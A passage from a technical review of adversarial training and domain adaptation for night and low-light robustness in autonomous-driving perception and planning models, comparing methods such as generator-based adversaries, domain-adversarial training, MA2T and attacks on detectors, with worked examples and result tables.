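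These were small networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 units, and they controlled only the steering. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) states more generally that verification works only for networks of modest size. It analysed a taxiing aircraft by dividing the run into bright and dark periods, because the aircraft's vision network performed very differently in the two. A team could divide a drive in the same way and set separate limits for each kind of light.

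The blended images are not quite realistic either, because a blend halfway between day and night shows headlights at half strength, whereas at dusk they are fully on. But Ghalan and colleagues had a good reason to start from rendered images. They first tried a standard formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. An adversary that uses a formula may therefore train a network on the wrong problem, even when its images look right to a person.

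## Learning the change of light from day and night images

A team that has real night images can use them to learn how to turn daytime photographs into convincing night ones, which no simple formula can do. The night images need no labels and don't have to show the same streets as the daytime ones.

A team can use day and night images to train a generator that turns day images into night images, then let an adversary control the generator. Alternatively, the team can train the driving model to produce features that look the same by day and by night, without modeling how night images look.

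### An adversary that controls a generator

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train a generator G that takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ, and returns the same scene in different light. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(G(x_i,\delta)),\,y_i\big)$$

where Δ is the range of δ that the adversary may use. This is the objective for hand-written lighting settings with G in place of the formula, so nobody has to decide in advance what each number in δ controls. For traffic-sign images 64 pixels wide, δ has eight numbers, whereas a pixel-level adversary would choose 12,288.

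The generator is a network called MUNIT. Its encoder splits an image into a content code, meant to describe the scene, and a style code, meant to describe conditions such as light. To turn day into night, a decoder combines the content code of a day image with a new style code, δ. MUNIT is trained to rebuild each image from its own codes and to recover the right codes from a generated image. It is also trained to produce night images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated night images from real ones.

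Robey and colleagues train the generator first and then keep it fixed. They train the classifier on each generated image and its original, with equal weight on both.

They compare several ways of choosing δ. A gradient search starts from δ = 0 and changes it step by step to increase the loss, as PGD does with pixels. A sampling search draws δ at random, typically ten times, and keeps the draw with the highest loss. Random choice uses a random δ regardless of its loss, so it is ordinary data augmentation with generated images.

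The sampling search is a weaker adversary than a separate search for each image, because it compares the total loss of whole batches. Suppose the loss on each image varies independently with δ, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The average over a batch of 64 images then has a standard deviation of only 1/8. The worst of ten draws is typically about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the search raises the average loss from 2 to about 2.19. Picking the worst of ten draws separately for each image would raise it to about 3.54.

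### The traffic-sign experiment

The main test involving light used GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. Robey and colleagues put images with a mean pixel value below 40 in a dark set and those above 170 in a bright set. They trained the classifier on labelled dark images and the generator to turn dark images into bright ones, then tested the classifier on bright images. The experiment therefore went from "night" to "day", the opposite of what most driving teams need.

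Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes a version limited to the ten largest sign classes. In its text, standard and pixel-level adversarial training have accuracies near 50%, and the generator adds 10 to 20 points. In its table, those baselines are higher, at 65.0% and 67.6%, and the gains over standard training are 10 to 17 points.

The thesis also includes two bright-to-dark tests, one on photographs of house numbers and the other on CURE-TSR, another set of traffic signs.

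| Training | Signs, dark to bright (2020 paper) | Signs, dark to bright (thesis) | House numbers, bright to dark | CURE-TSR signs, bright to dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.3% | 65.0% | 33.3% | 47.6% |
| Pixel-level adversarial | 34.7% | 67.6% | 30.6% | 43.6% |
| Generator, one random δ | – | 78.5% | 68.2% | 73.0% |
| Generator, several random δ | 48.3% | 82.0% | 63.2% | 72.4% |
| Generator, worst of ten draws | 50.4% | 79.1% | 66.5% | 71.4% |
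| Generator, gradient search | 64.8% | 74.8% | 19.3% | 67.8% |

The generator clearly helps, but the adversarial gradient search mostly doesn't. In the thesis, random sampling gave the best result in all three tests, and on house numbers the gradient search did worse than standard training. The thesis suggests that the gradient search stays too close to its starting point, while random sampling covers the whole range of light. The exception is the 2020 sign test, where the gradient search beat the next best method by 14 points. Robey and colleagues suggest using the gradient search to prepare for a single difficult condition, and sampling when conditions vary more.

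More searching didn't reliably help either. In another test on house numbers, using ten gradient steps instead of one lowered accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%, while using twenty random draws instead of one raised it only from 81.2% to 83.2%.

These tests do not closely match night driving. The classifiers were small networks, and their inputs were cropped signs and digits. The darkened CURE-TSR images are simulated, although the thesis describes them as taken at night. The GTSRB and house-number images are real, but a low mean pixel value could come from deep shade or a short exposure as easily as from night. A sign's own colours also affect its mean, so the bright set probably contains more signs with large white areas. Some of the measured change may therefore come from differences between the signs rather than the light.

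The CURE-TSR result is still useful because the generator was trained on GTSRB, without any CURE-TSR images. (The thesis says in one place that this generator brightens signs and in another that it darkens them, but only darkening fits the test.) A team with night drives from one city could try the same approach by training a generator on them and applying it to labelled daytime images from another city.

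### Training against a discriminator

Domain-adversarial training needs no generator. It divides the driving model into a feature extractor, with parameters θ_f, and a predictor, with parameters θ_y, that turns the features into detections or steering. A discriminator with parameters θ_d looks at the same features and learns to tell whether they came from a day or a night image. The objective is

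$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_y}\ \max_{\theta_d}\ \ L_y(\theta_f,\theta_y) - \lambda\,L_d(\theta_f,\theta_d)$$

L_y is the driving loss on labelled day images, and L_d is the discriminator's loss on day and night images together. The discriminator learns to make L_d small, while the feature extractor learns to make it large without raising L_y too much. λ sets the balance between the two losses.

Ordinary gradient descent would move the features in the wrong direction, making day and night easier to tell apart. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solves this with a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. In the forward pass the layer does nothing, and in the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ:

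$$R(h) = h \qquad \frac{dR}{dh} = -\lambda I$$

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) notes that no real function satisfies both of these equations. The layer still works because software can compute the forward and backward passes by separate rules.

Suppose a single feature h is 0.8 for a day image and 0.2 for a night image. The discriminator estimates the probability of night as 1/(1 + e^{5(h − 0.5)}), which is 82% for the night image. Its loss for that image is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, and the gradient of the loss with respect to h is +0.91. Without the reversal layer, gradient descent would lower h below 0.2 and make the night image easier to recognise. With λ = 1, the reversal layer changes the gradient to −0.91, so descent raises h towards the day value. For the day image the signs are opposite, so h falls. The two values move towards each other until the discriminator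 does no better than chance.

Robey and colleagues tested a related method, ADDA, which trains a separate feature extractor for the new condition. When images of house numbers went from dark to bright, ADDA raised accuracy from 30.5% to 60.1%. But matching features can also make a model much less accurate, as in the 2020 sign test, where ADDA lowered accuracy from 40.3% to 27.6%.

### Segmenting streets at night

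*DANNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) provides the best comparison on real night streets. The networks were trained on labelled daytime scenes from Cityscapes and unlabelled night images from Dark Zurich, then tested on 151 other Dark Zurich night images. AdaptSegNet is an earlier method whose discriminator takes the predicted map of classes as input instead of features inside the network. The scores below measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, and all come from the same base network, DeepLab-v2.

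| Class | No adaptation | AdaptSegNet | DANNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 79.0% | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Pavement | 21.8% | 44.2% | 53.4% |
| Car | 64.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% |
| Truck | 6.4% | 45.1% | 22.0% |
| Person | 37.4% | 35.9% | 44.2% |
| Traffic light | 20.2% | 5.6% | 31.5% |
| Sky | 18.0% | 1.2% | 82.3% |
| Average of 19 classes | 28.8% | 30.4% | 42.5% |

AdaptSegNet gained only 1.6 points on average, and trucks account for all of the gain. The average over the other 18 classes fell from 30.0% to 29.6%. Roads and pavements improved, but the network almost stopped recognising the sky and lost most of its ability to find traffic lights. A plausible reason is that a discriminator given class maps tests only whether the layout resembles a daytime street, so a black sky labelled as a tall building could pass.

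AdaptSegNet did much better on another set of 50 night images, where it raised the average from 25.4% to 34.5%. But only two of those images have the sky labelled, so the errors that lowered its score most on Dark Zurich hardly affect the average there.

DANNet also uses discriminators, but unlike AdaptSegNet, it learns from paired day and night images. Wu and colleagues matched each of 2,416 night images with a daytime image from roughly the same GPS position. The network's predictions on the day image then serve as labels for things in the night image that don't move, such as roads, signs and sky. Another small network adjusts the lighting so that day and night images look more alike.

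DANNet relies heavily on the paired images. On 50 validation images, it averaged 36.8% with a different base network, PSPNet, but only 22.8% without the daytime half of the pairs. AdaptSegNet averaged 20.2%. DANNet's results are therefore stronger evidence for driving the same route by day and night than for using discriminators.

The pairs of day and night images can't supply labels for anything that moves, and in the table DANNet scores 10 points lower on cars than the network with no adaptation. But the score for cars rose with the two other base networks that Wu and colleagues tried.

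*Improving Nighttime Driving-Scene Segmentation via Dual Image-adaptive Learnable Filters* (2022) says earlier methods had weak results because researchers had mostly designed them to adapt from computer-game images to photographs, or from one city to another, always in daylight.

Later work relies more on self-training, in which a network's confident predictions on unlabelled night images become labels for further training. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) uses a large pre-trained network to provide these labels. Its detector, adapted from clear days to clear nights on BDD100K, scored 9.2 points higher than Adaptive Teacher, an earlier method that combines self-training with a discriminator.

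### When night scenes contain different objects

Matching features can fail even if the training works perfectly, because day and night images differ in more than light. Suppose pedestrians occupy 10% of image patches by day but only 2% at night, when fewer people are out. If day and night features have exactly the same distribution, the predictor must label the same share of patches as pedestrians in both. A predictor that makes no mistakes by day therefore labels 10% of patches as pedestrians at night too, so at least 8% of its night labels are wrong.

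Changing the predictor can only move the errors around. If it reports pedestrians in a share q of patches, and the true shares are p_day and p_night, then

$$\text{error}_{day} + \text{error}_{night} \ \ge\ |q-p_{day}| + |q-p_{night}| \ \ge\ |p_{day}-p_{night}|$$

In this example, the two error rates always add up to at least 8 points.

Features can also be matched wrongly when objects are equally common in the day and night images. *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019), a survey, describes the criticism that a single discriminator aligns the overall distributions without accounting for the separate groups within them. The features of a lit bus at night could end up where those of a daytime shop window used to be, and the discriminator would not penalize the mismatch. According to *SePiCo* (2022), this kind of training is less stable than self-training because it lacks information about whole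 categories.

A team can reduce the problem by collecting day and night images on the same roads with similar traffic. It can also lower λ, so that the features match less closely and keep more of what distinguishes one object from another.

### Adversarial style augmentation

*Adversarial Style Augmentation for Domain Generalized Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2022) describes AdvStyle, which needs no night images at all. It treats the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each colour channel as the image's style. For every training image, the adversary replaces them with new values μ′ and σ′ that increase the segmentation loss:

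$$x' = \sigma'\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

The network then trains on both the original and the altered image. The adversary sets only six numbers, two each for red, green and blue, by following the gradient.

If the red channel has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 50, and the adversary changes them to 80 and 30, red values of 200 and 50 become 128 and 38. This is the simple lighting model x′ = ax + b with a = 0.6 and b = 8, so AdvStyle searches over brightness and contrast in each channel and can't produce headlights or shadows either. The size of the change also needs a limit, because a standard deviation of 0 would give every pixel in the channel the same value.

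The paper reports that AdvStyle improves segmentation on kinds of street scenes that were not in its training data. That makes it a reasonable choice for a team with no night images, but the improvement could come from better handling of different cameras or cities rather than different light. A team would need a separate score on night images to show that it helps at night.

### Light that the adversary can't produce

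A generator trained only on lit city streets is unlikely to produce a realistic unlit country road for any choice of δ. Similarly, training against a discriminator can't make the features insensitive to glare if its unlabelled images contain no low sun.

The search may not cover all the lighting conditions the generator has learned. MUNIT trains with style codes drawn from a normal distribution, but Robey and colleagues limited each of the eight numbers in δ to between −1 and 1. Only about 5% of random draws have all eight numbers in that range (0.683⁸), so the adversary could not reach many of the conditions used to train the generator.

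The classifier can sometimes cope with stronger versions of a condition than the generator has seen. In the thesis, a generator learned to add the mildest of five levels of simulated shadow to CURE-TSR signs. At the strongest level, classifiers trained with it by sampling or random choice were almost 10 percentage points more accurate than those trained without it. Robey and colleagues found a larger gain in haze. With a generator trained on level 2 haze, accuracy at level 5 was 70.1%, compared with 47.5% for standard training that included labelled level 2 images. Both tests used more severe versions of a condition the generator had already learned, so they don't show that a generator trained on dusk would help with headlight glare.

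Both methods train on night images, even if unlabelled, so a final test of unfamiliar light needs another condition, such as low sun, that is absent from the training data of both the generator and the discriminator.

### Generators that corrupt the labels

The training objective depends on G changing only the light, but the generator's training doesn't guarantee this. Its discriminator rewards images that resemble real night images, which may contain fewer pedestrians and more lit signs. Removing a pedestrian or adding a tail light can therefore make an image more typical of night. The label doesn't change, so the detector learns to report a pedestrian on an empty road, or to ignore a tail light because no car is labelled there.

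A worst-case search makes this worse because it favors corrupted images. Suppose one δ leaves a pedestrian dim but visible, and the detector gives a 60% probability of a pedestrian. The loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Another δ erases the pedestrian, and the detector correctly gives a probability of 1%. The loss is then 4.6, because the image is still labeled as having a pedestrian, so the adversary selects this second δ. If 2% of generated images have such an error, random choice puts errors into 2% of the training images it generates. Taking the worst of ten for each image could raise this to 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). This may partly explain why random choice did so well in Robey's tests.

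Even small shifts in the generated image matter. If the generator moves a lane line by 20 pixels, in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the line moves by 0.4 metres at a distance of 20 metres. That is half of the 0.8 metres that a 1.9-metre-wide car has to spare on each side in a 3.5-metre lane. With the original labels, a lane detector learns to place the line 0.4 metres from the paint, and a steering network learns to follow the lane's old position.

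*Bridging Day and Night* (2026) reports that objects invented by the image generator add wrong labels and false detections, especially for classes that are ambiguous or sensitive to light. On BDD100K, detectors trained on images from some day-to-night generators scored below the study's lower bound, so the translated images hurt detection overall. The paper's own generator is trained with two added losses, one to locate invented objects and one to suppress the features that produce them.

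In a simpler test, Robey and colleagues found that generator quality matters. They trained a generator to change the contrast of house-number images, saved copies of it after between 10 and 4,000 training steps, and trained a classifier with each copy. The earliest copy produced noise and gave no real benefit, and accuracy rose as the generator improved. But a generator can produce realistic streets and still leave out a pedestrian, so a team should also check the generated images against the labels. The images with the highest loss are the best place to start, since a worst-case search will choose those most often.

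## Adversarial training of detectors and multi-module driving systems

A full driving system has several losses because it uses the same image for detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction and planning. A change to the image that makes one task harder can make another easier. A team must therefore choose which loss the adversary should maximise, where in the network to apply the adversary's changes, and how much weight to give each task.

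### Which loss to attack

The simplest choice is a weighted sum of the losses:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta \in S}\ \sum_j w_j\,L_j\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_{ij}\big)$$

Here L_j is the loss for task j, w_j is its weight, and y_ij is the correct output for that task on image i.

An attack on the sum of the detection and planning losses can expose the planner to less than its worst case, while an attack on the planning loss alone can make detection easier. Suppose brightening one pixel by one level raises the detection loss by 0.05 and lowers the planning loss by 0.01, and brightening a second pixel by one level lowers them by 0.02 and 0.03. With equal weights and a budget of 8 levels per pixel, an adversary attacking the sum brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, which raises the detection loss by 0.56 and the planning loss by 0.16. An adversary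 attacking only the planning loss darkens both pixels, which raises the planning loss by 0.32 but lowers the detection loss by 0.24.

A task can also dominate the sum just because its loss is numerically larger. *NVAutoNet* (2023) describes a remedy for ordinary training, which is to divide each task's loss by its total over the previous epoch. If detection losses added up to 5,000 and lane losses to 50, weights of 1/5,000 and 1/50 would make the two count equally. Engineers can then raise the weight of any task they consider more important.

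Attackers also have to balance objectives. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacked steering and acceleration together, adjusting the weight of each objective so that both progressed at a similar rate. On one driving model, it caused an average steering error of 29.2 degrees, 6.6 degrees more than an earlier attack on steering alone. The two attacks differ in other ways, but the result shows that adding a second objective doesn't have to weaken the attack on steering.

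Training a model on more than one task can improve its resistance to attack. *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020) paired each of 11 vision tasks with other tasks and trained on attacks against either the main task alone or both tasks. Adding a second task improved robustness in 90 of 110 cases and clean performance in 70, even though the second task had a weight of only 0.01.

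### Perturbing the links between modules

In *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed MA2T, which they present as the first adversarial training method for end-to-end driving models. They applied it to UniAD and to VAD, a planner that represents the scene as vectors.

In UniAD, MA2T perturbs the image and four internal links: tracking to motion prediction, mapping to motion prediction, motion prediction to occupancy, and motion prediction to planning. It uses five steps of PGD to optimize all five perturbations together to raise the total loss. Zhang and colleagues also tried optimizing each perturbation to raise its own module's loss, or all of them to raise the planning loss, but using the total loss produced the most robust planner.

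Perturbing the links could help with poor light if it teaches the planner to tolerate the detector's errors. But the adversary can also choose internal values that no image would produce, which is also a weakness of RLAT. Darkness enters only through the camera and affects all the links in a coordinated way.

MA2T updates the loss weights every 100 batches. It first divides each module's latest loss by the one before, giving a ratio R_j, and then computes

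$$\gamma_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma_R}\right) \qquad W_j^{new} = r\,W_j + (1-r)\,\frac{N\gamma_j}{\sum_k \gamma_k}$$

where R̄ and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios, N is the number of modules, and r is 0.2. Modules that improve slowly get more weight. If the losses of five modules fall by 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and all the weights start at 1, the slowest module's weight rises to 2.29 and the fastest module's falls to 0.32. These are large changes for such small differences, because dividing by σ_R magnifies them.

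However, the weights that Zhang and colleagues report barely moved, with planning at 1.023 and mapping at 0.981. Their code probably differs from the published formula. Their pseudocode also inverts the ratio, which would give more weight to the modules that improve fastest. Both points are worth checking when reimplementing MA2T.

It is also hard to tell how much the adaptive weights help. Removing them raised the planning error under PGD from 1.23 to 1.31 metres. But the main results give 1.72 metres for what appears to be the same model and attack, and this unexplained difference is much larger than the 0.08-metre benefit.

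### The cost of training

One epoch of MA2T on UniAD took a full day on eight A800 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a trained model for three epochs. UniAD's planning error under PGD fell from 2.43 metres to 1.72 by the third epoch, and two more days of training lowered it only to 1.68. VAD needed ten epochs.

Each batch takes about six times the usual computation because it needs five search steps and one training step. Three adversarial epochs therefore take about as much computation as 18 ordinary ones, and UniAD's original training took 20. Perturbing the internal links adds little computation, since one backward pass gives the gradients for all five places.

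Choosing the settings takes longer. Trying five pixel budgets at three days each takes 15 days, and running each one three times takes 45. The choice matters because both halving and doubling the image budget gave worse results. Zhang and colleagues seem to have chosen their settings using the same PGD attack that appears in their main results, which makes those results somewhat optimistic.

### Results for UniAD and VAD

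The main test, run open-loop on nuScenes, measured the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over the next three seconds. "Conventional" is the average for four models that Zhang and colleagues trained with FGSM or one of three forms of PGD.

| Test | UniAD: untreated | UniAD: conventional | UniAD: MA2T | VAD: untreated | VAD: conventional | VAD: MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
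| Clean images | 1.08 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.24 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0.94 |
| PGD, pixel budget | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.89 |
| PGD, ℓ2 limit | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.42 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 1.24 |

AutoAttack combines several attacks and is usually the hardest of these to resist. MA2T cut UniAD's error under AutoAttack by 0.77 metres but raised its error on clean inputs by 0.20 metres. That could be a reasonable tradeoff for a team worried about attacks, though conventional training did better against FGSM.

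MA2T is much harder to justify for VAD. It raised the clean error by 0.35 metres, or almost half, and lowered the error under AutoAttack by only 0.11 metres. The paper's text reports an improvement of 0.58 metres for VAD, but the largest in its results table is 0.11.

Conventional adversarial training usually made VAD worse, even under attack. Across four training methods and six attacks, the trained model beat the original only once, when training with FGSM lowered the error under the ℓ2 attack from 1.24 to 1.18 metres. Training had little error to remove, because most of the attacks added less than half a metre to the original model's error, while training itself added about that much on clean images.

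Open-loop planning error is also a doubtful metric. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites evidence that removing the camera input leaves this error almost unchanged on nuScenes, because the car's own motion predicts much of its path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains that UniAD receives this motion through a separate input. Adversarial training could therefore reduce the planning error by teaching the model to rely less on the camera. A team could check for this by measuring how much blanking the images raises the error before and after adversarial training. If the increase is smaller after training, part of the robustness comes from relying less on the camera.

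The size of the perturbations is also unclear, because Zhang and colleagues used an image budget of 0.8 in training and 0.2 in testing without stating the scale. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the training budget is 204 of 255 brightness levels, enough to black out most of an image. If pixels run from 0 to 255, it is less than one level, and the adversary could not visibly change the light.

### Closed-loop driving and natural corruptions

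Zhang and colleagues also tested the models in the CARLA simulator, adding a single noise pattern to every image. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for mistakes. The attack lowered UniAD's score only from 39.42 to 37.91, which left little to recover, and the score under attack after MA2T was 38.86. VAD's score fell from 37.72 to 25.64. Its score under attack after MA2T is 35.39 in the results table but 26.87 in the text, so it's unclear whether MA2T recovered most of the loss or very little of it. The comparison also leaves out the MA2T-trained models' scores without an attack, so it doesn't show whether the training worsens ordinary closed-loop driving.

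The results for natural corruptions are open-loop planning errors, although the abstract mentions these corruptions alongside the CARLA tests. The six corruptions were contrast, frost, snow, Gaussian noise, shot noise and spatter. Only contrast directly concerns light, although shot noise imitates one effect of dim light on a sensor. The six did not include darkness, glare or shadow.

Average error across the corruptions fell by 0.15 metres, but as on CIFAR-10, the average could hide worse performance on contrast. A team considering MA2T for night driving would need to see the change in error for contrast alone, and then test the model on nuScenes' real night scenes.

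### One attack in training, another in testing

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested adversarial training on two models. Supercombo, the network in the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, estimates the distance to the car ahead. YOLOv8 is a widely used object detector, which they set to find only stop signs.

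For the distance task, they altered the part of the image containing the car ahead. They used random Gaussian noise, FGSM, Auto-PGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and CAP-Attack, which updates a patch on the car from frame to frame. They then retrained the model on an equal mix of all four. The table gives average errors in metres, where a positive error means the model overestimates the distance to the car ahead.

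| Attack | 0–20 m: before | 0–20 m: after | 60–80 m: before | 60–80 m: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | −43.04 |
| FGSM | 18.34 | 4.17 | 4.65 | 0.16 |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 | 5.84 | 8.49 | 1.47 |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 | 4.89 | 6.83 | 0.79 |

The large gain at close range matters for safety, because a car 15 metres ahead that seems to be 49 metres away might not trigger the brakes. With an error of −43 metres, a car 70 metres ahead would instead seem to be 27 metres away, and the system might brake hard for no reason.

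Chen and colleagues suggest that the training improved close-range estimates at the expense of distant ones. But the same model had small average errors at 60 to 80 metres under the other three attacks, so distance alone can't explain the −43.04. A few extreme predictions or a mistake in the data could have caused it. The small averages could also include large errors, since errors of +20 and −20 metres average to zero. Reporting the mean absolute error would avoid this.

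For stop signs, CAP-Attack was replaced by RP2, which designs stickers for the surface of a sign. The scores below are average precision, which is 100% for a perfect detector.

| Retrained on | Gaussian noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | RP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 70.5% | 72.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% |
| Gaussian noise | – | 89.3% | 95.6% | 84.0% |
| FGSM | 94.5% | – | 95.1% | 87.8% |
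| Auto-PGD | 98.9% | 85.6% | – | 85.6% |
| RP2 | 55.1% | 40.8% | 88.1% | – |
| Mix of four attacks | 90.6% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 82.0% |

Training on RP2 lowered the detector's score under FGSM from 72.7% to 40.8%. RP2 changes only the sign's surface and favours colours that a printer can reproduce, while FGSM changes every pixel slightly. A detector could learn to cope with stickers by relying more on the sign's outline and surroundings, which FGSM also alters. The training set had only 416 images, so the detector may have learned only what these particular stickers look like.

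Every retrained model in the table did worse on RP2 than the original, including the one trained partly on RP2. Training on one kind of change can thus reduce resistance to another, even when both are attacks on the same stop signs. Chen and colleagues didn't test dimming an image, which differs from all four. RP2 simulates different lighting conditions so that its stickers work in all of them, but this doesn't teach the detector to recognise ordinary signs in the dark.

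### Why weak attacks give false confidence

Auto-PGD barely affected YOLOv8, which still scored 95.1%, while random noise lowered the score to 70.5%. Auto-PGD searches for the most damaging change, so it should do more damage than random noise of similar size. Either the noise was much larger or the search failed. Chen and colleagues suggest that detecting a single class is too easy for Auto-PGD to disrupt, but this doesn't explain why random noise disrupted it so much. High scores against Auto-PGD are therefore weak evidence that a retrained detector is robust.

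Some of the MA2T results have a similar problem. The MA2T-trained VAD had a planning error of 1.08 metres on clean images, but only 0.94 under FGSM and 0.89 under PGD. These attacks failed against planning, though they may have succeeded against another task, because they maximised the total loss, which can rise while the planning loss falls.

Zhang and colleagues' attack on planning did much more damage. Under this attack, MA2T cut UniAD's error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies an error of about 6.0 metres without MA2T and about 2.5 with it, well above the 1.78 under AutoAttack. The attack could also alter the links between modules, which an attacker outside the car couldn't do, but it shows that the AutoAttack result is not the worst case. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacks the part of a planner that scores possible paths, and succeeded every time against models with three common input-processing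 defences.

Testing a retrained model on old attack images also gives false confidence. Chen and colleagues appear to have tested their retrained models on images made in advance, without searching for new weaknesses after training. The two-pixel steering model from earlier outputs 0.05x₁ − 0.02x₂. Its worst change within 8 levels brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, moving the steering by 0.56 degrees. Suppose retraining turns the model into 0.02x₁ + 0.03x₂, which gives the same 3.8 degrees on the original image. The old attack now moves the steering by only 0.08 degrees, which suggests that retraining worked well, but a new attack that brightens both pixels would move it by 0.40 degrees.

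Weak attacks also cause problems in training. If the attack searches with a single gradient step, the network can learn to make the gradient at the original image misleading. The step then misses nearby changes that would cause errors, so training loss falls and the network does well when tested with the same attack. Similarly, if a lighting adversary tries only a few brightness settings, the network can learn those settings and still fail between them.

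A few checks catch most of these failures. The attack should do more damage than random changes of the same size, and more search steps or a larger budget should not make it weaker. The team should run the search again on the final model, attacking the planning loss as well as the total loss. If any check fails, the measured robustness is probably higher than the model's true robustness.

### Bird's-eye-view detectors

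Many current driving systems combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a paint pattern that hides a car from these systems, then fine-tuned eight models on 500 simulated samples of the painted car. The camouflage had reduced BEVFormer-base's detection score, where 1 is perfect, from 0.618 with normal paint to 0.191, and fine-tuning restored it to 0.615. BEVFormer-small's score fell from 0.721 to 0.285 and recovered only to 0.479.

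After retraining, one of the segmentation models scored 0.614 on the camouflaged car, higher than the 0.509 it had scored on the car with normal paint before retraining. It may have learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a car. Lyu and colleagues tested the retrained models on the same camouflage, so their results don't show whether a new pattern would hide the car again. They leave a systematic study of lighting to future work.

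*SABER* (2025) tested the opposite kind of transfer. It fine-tuned a bird's-eye-view detector, BEVDet, for two epochs with PGD images in place of 10% of the training data. An adversarial 3D object placed in the scene still caused a large drop in detection, even though the attackers had designed it against the original model. Two epochs with so few altered images is weak adversarial training, but a team fine-tuning a large model on a limited budget might well choose something similar.

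### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models, such as Alpamayo R1, build a driving planner on a large network trained on images and text. Nobody appears to have published such a model trained against worst-case images, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) describes defences for these models as largely unexplored. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call adversarial training impractical for large vision-language models because of its cost and because it lowers performance on unattacked inputs. They instead detect attacks and correct the model's text instructions. *AD²* (2026) also proposes an attack detector, for end-to-end driving models more generally.

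In robotics, *RobustVLA* (2025) trains robot-arm models against several kinds of disturbance, using an algorithm that learns which kind to apply next. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the training needed by reusing the parameter changes from adversarial training on one task to protect models for other tasks. On a real robot, this raised the success rate under printed adversarial patches from 20.3% to 45.8%.

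The closest work on light is also about robot arms. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, searched for the spotlight colour, brightness, height and beam width that most disrupted a robot. In simulation, the worst spotlight reduced success rates from 58–89% to zero on all three sets of tasks.

They formulated their defence as a worst-case search over saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, but the search took too much computation, so they used random settings instead. They also left hue unchanged. Models trained with random hues as well succeeded on at most 48.8% of real tasks that depended on colour, compared with 78.8% for an untreated model. With hue fixed, success rose to 95.0% in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. These results support the earlier concern that wide hue changes could teach a driving model to ignore the colour of traffic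 lights.

Researchers have tested driving models of this kind in different lighting, but so far without adversarial training. In *GWMDriveVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) halved the brightness of camera images from the NAVSIM benchmark, which scores plans from 0 to 100 while other traffic moves as recorded. AutoVLA's score fell from 89.48 to 80.41, while ReCogDrive-8B's fell only from 90.91 to 90.40. The models' ranking on clean images was therefore a poor guide to how well they coped with dimming.

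Fu and colleagues then trained a planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and dimmed images, without searching for the worst case. The average drop in score from blur and dimming shrank from 2.20 points to 0.38, and the score on clean images stayed the same. Because the training included dimming, the result doesn't show how the planner would handle unfamiliar light. But preparing for a known change this way takes much less computation than adversarial training. The large vision-language network stayed fixed, so they could compute its features once and reuse them, whereas an adversary that changes the image at every step would require running the network again each time.

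Average scores can also hide how much a plan changes in the dark. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj dimmed Alpamayo R1's images to 40% brightness, the average error hardly rose, but 51.7% of the plans moved by more than 5 metres. This distance seems to combine the shifts of all 64 waypoints, so 5 metres would be equivalent to moving each one by about 0.6 metres. A shift of that size can still take a car out of its lane, so a team should check the largest shifts individually as well as the average error.

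## What adversarial training costs in ordinary driving

Most driving is in ordinary conditions, so a small loss there can cancel a large gain in the dark. If 90% of a model's runs are by day, a 1-percentage-point rise in the daytime failure rate cancels a 9-point fall in the night rate. Pixel-level adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and MA2T made UniAD and VAD plan less accurately on clean images. But Shen and colleagues' lighting-based method raised clean accuracy in most of their tests.

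### Why resisting pixel changes can lower clean accuracy

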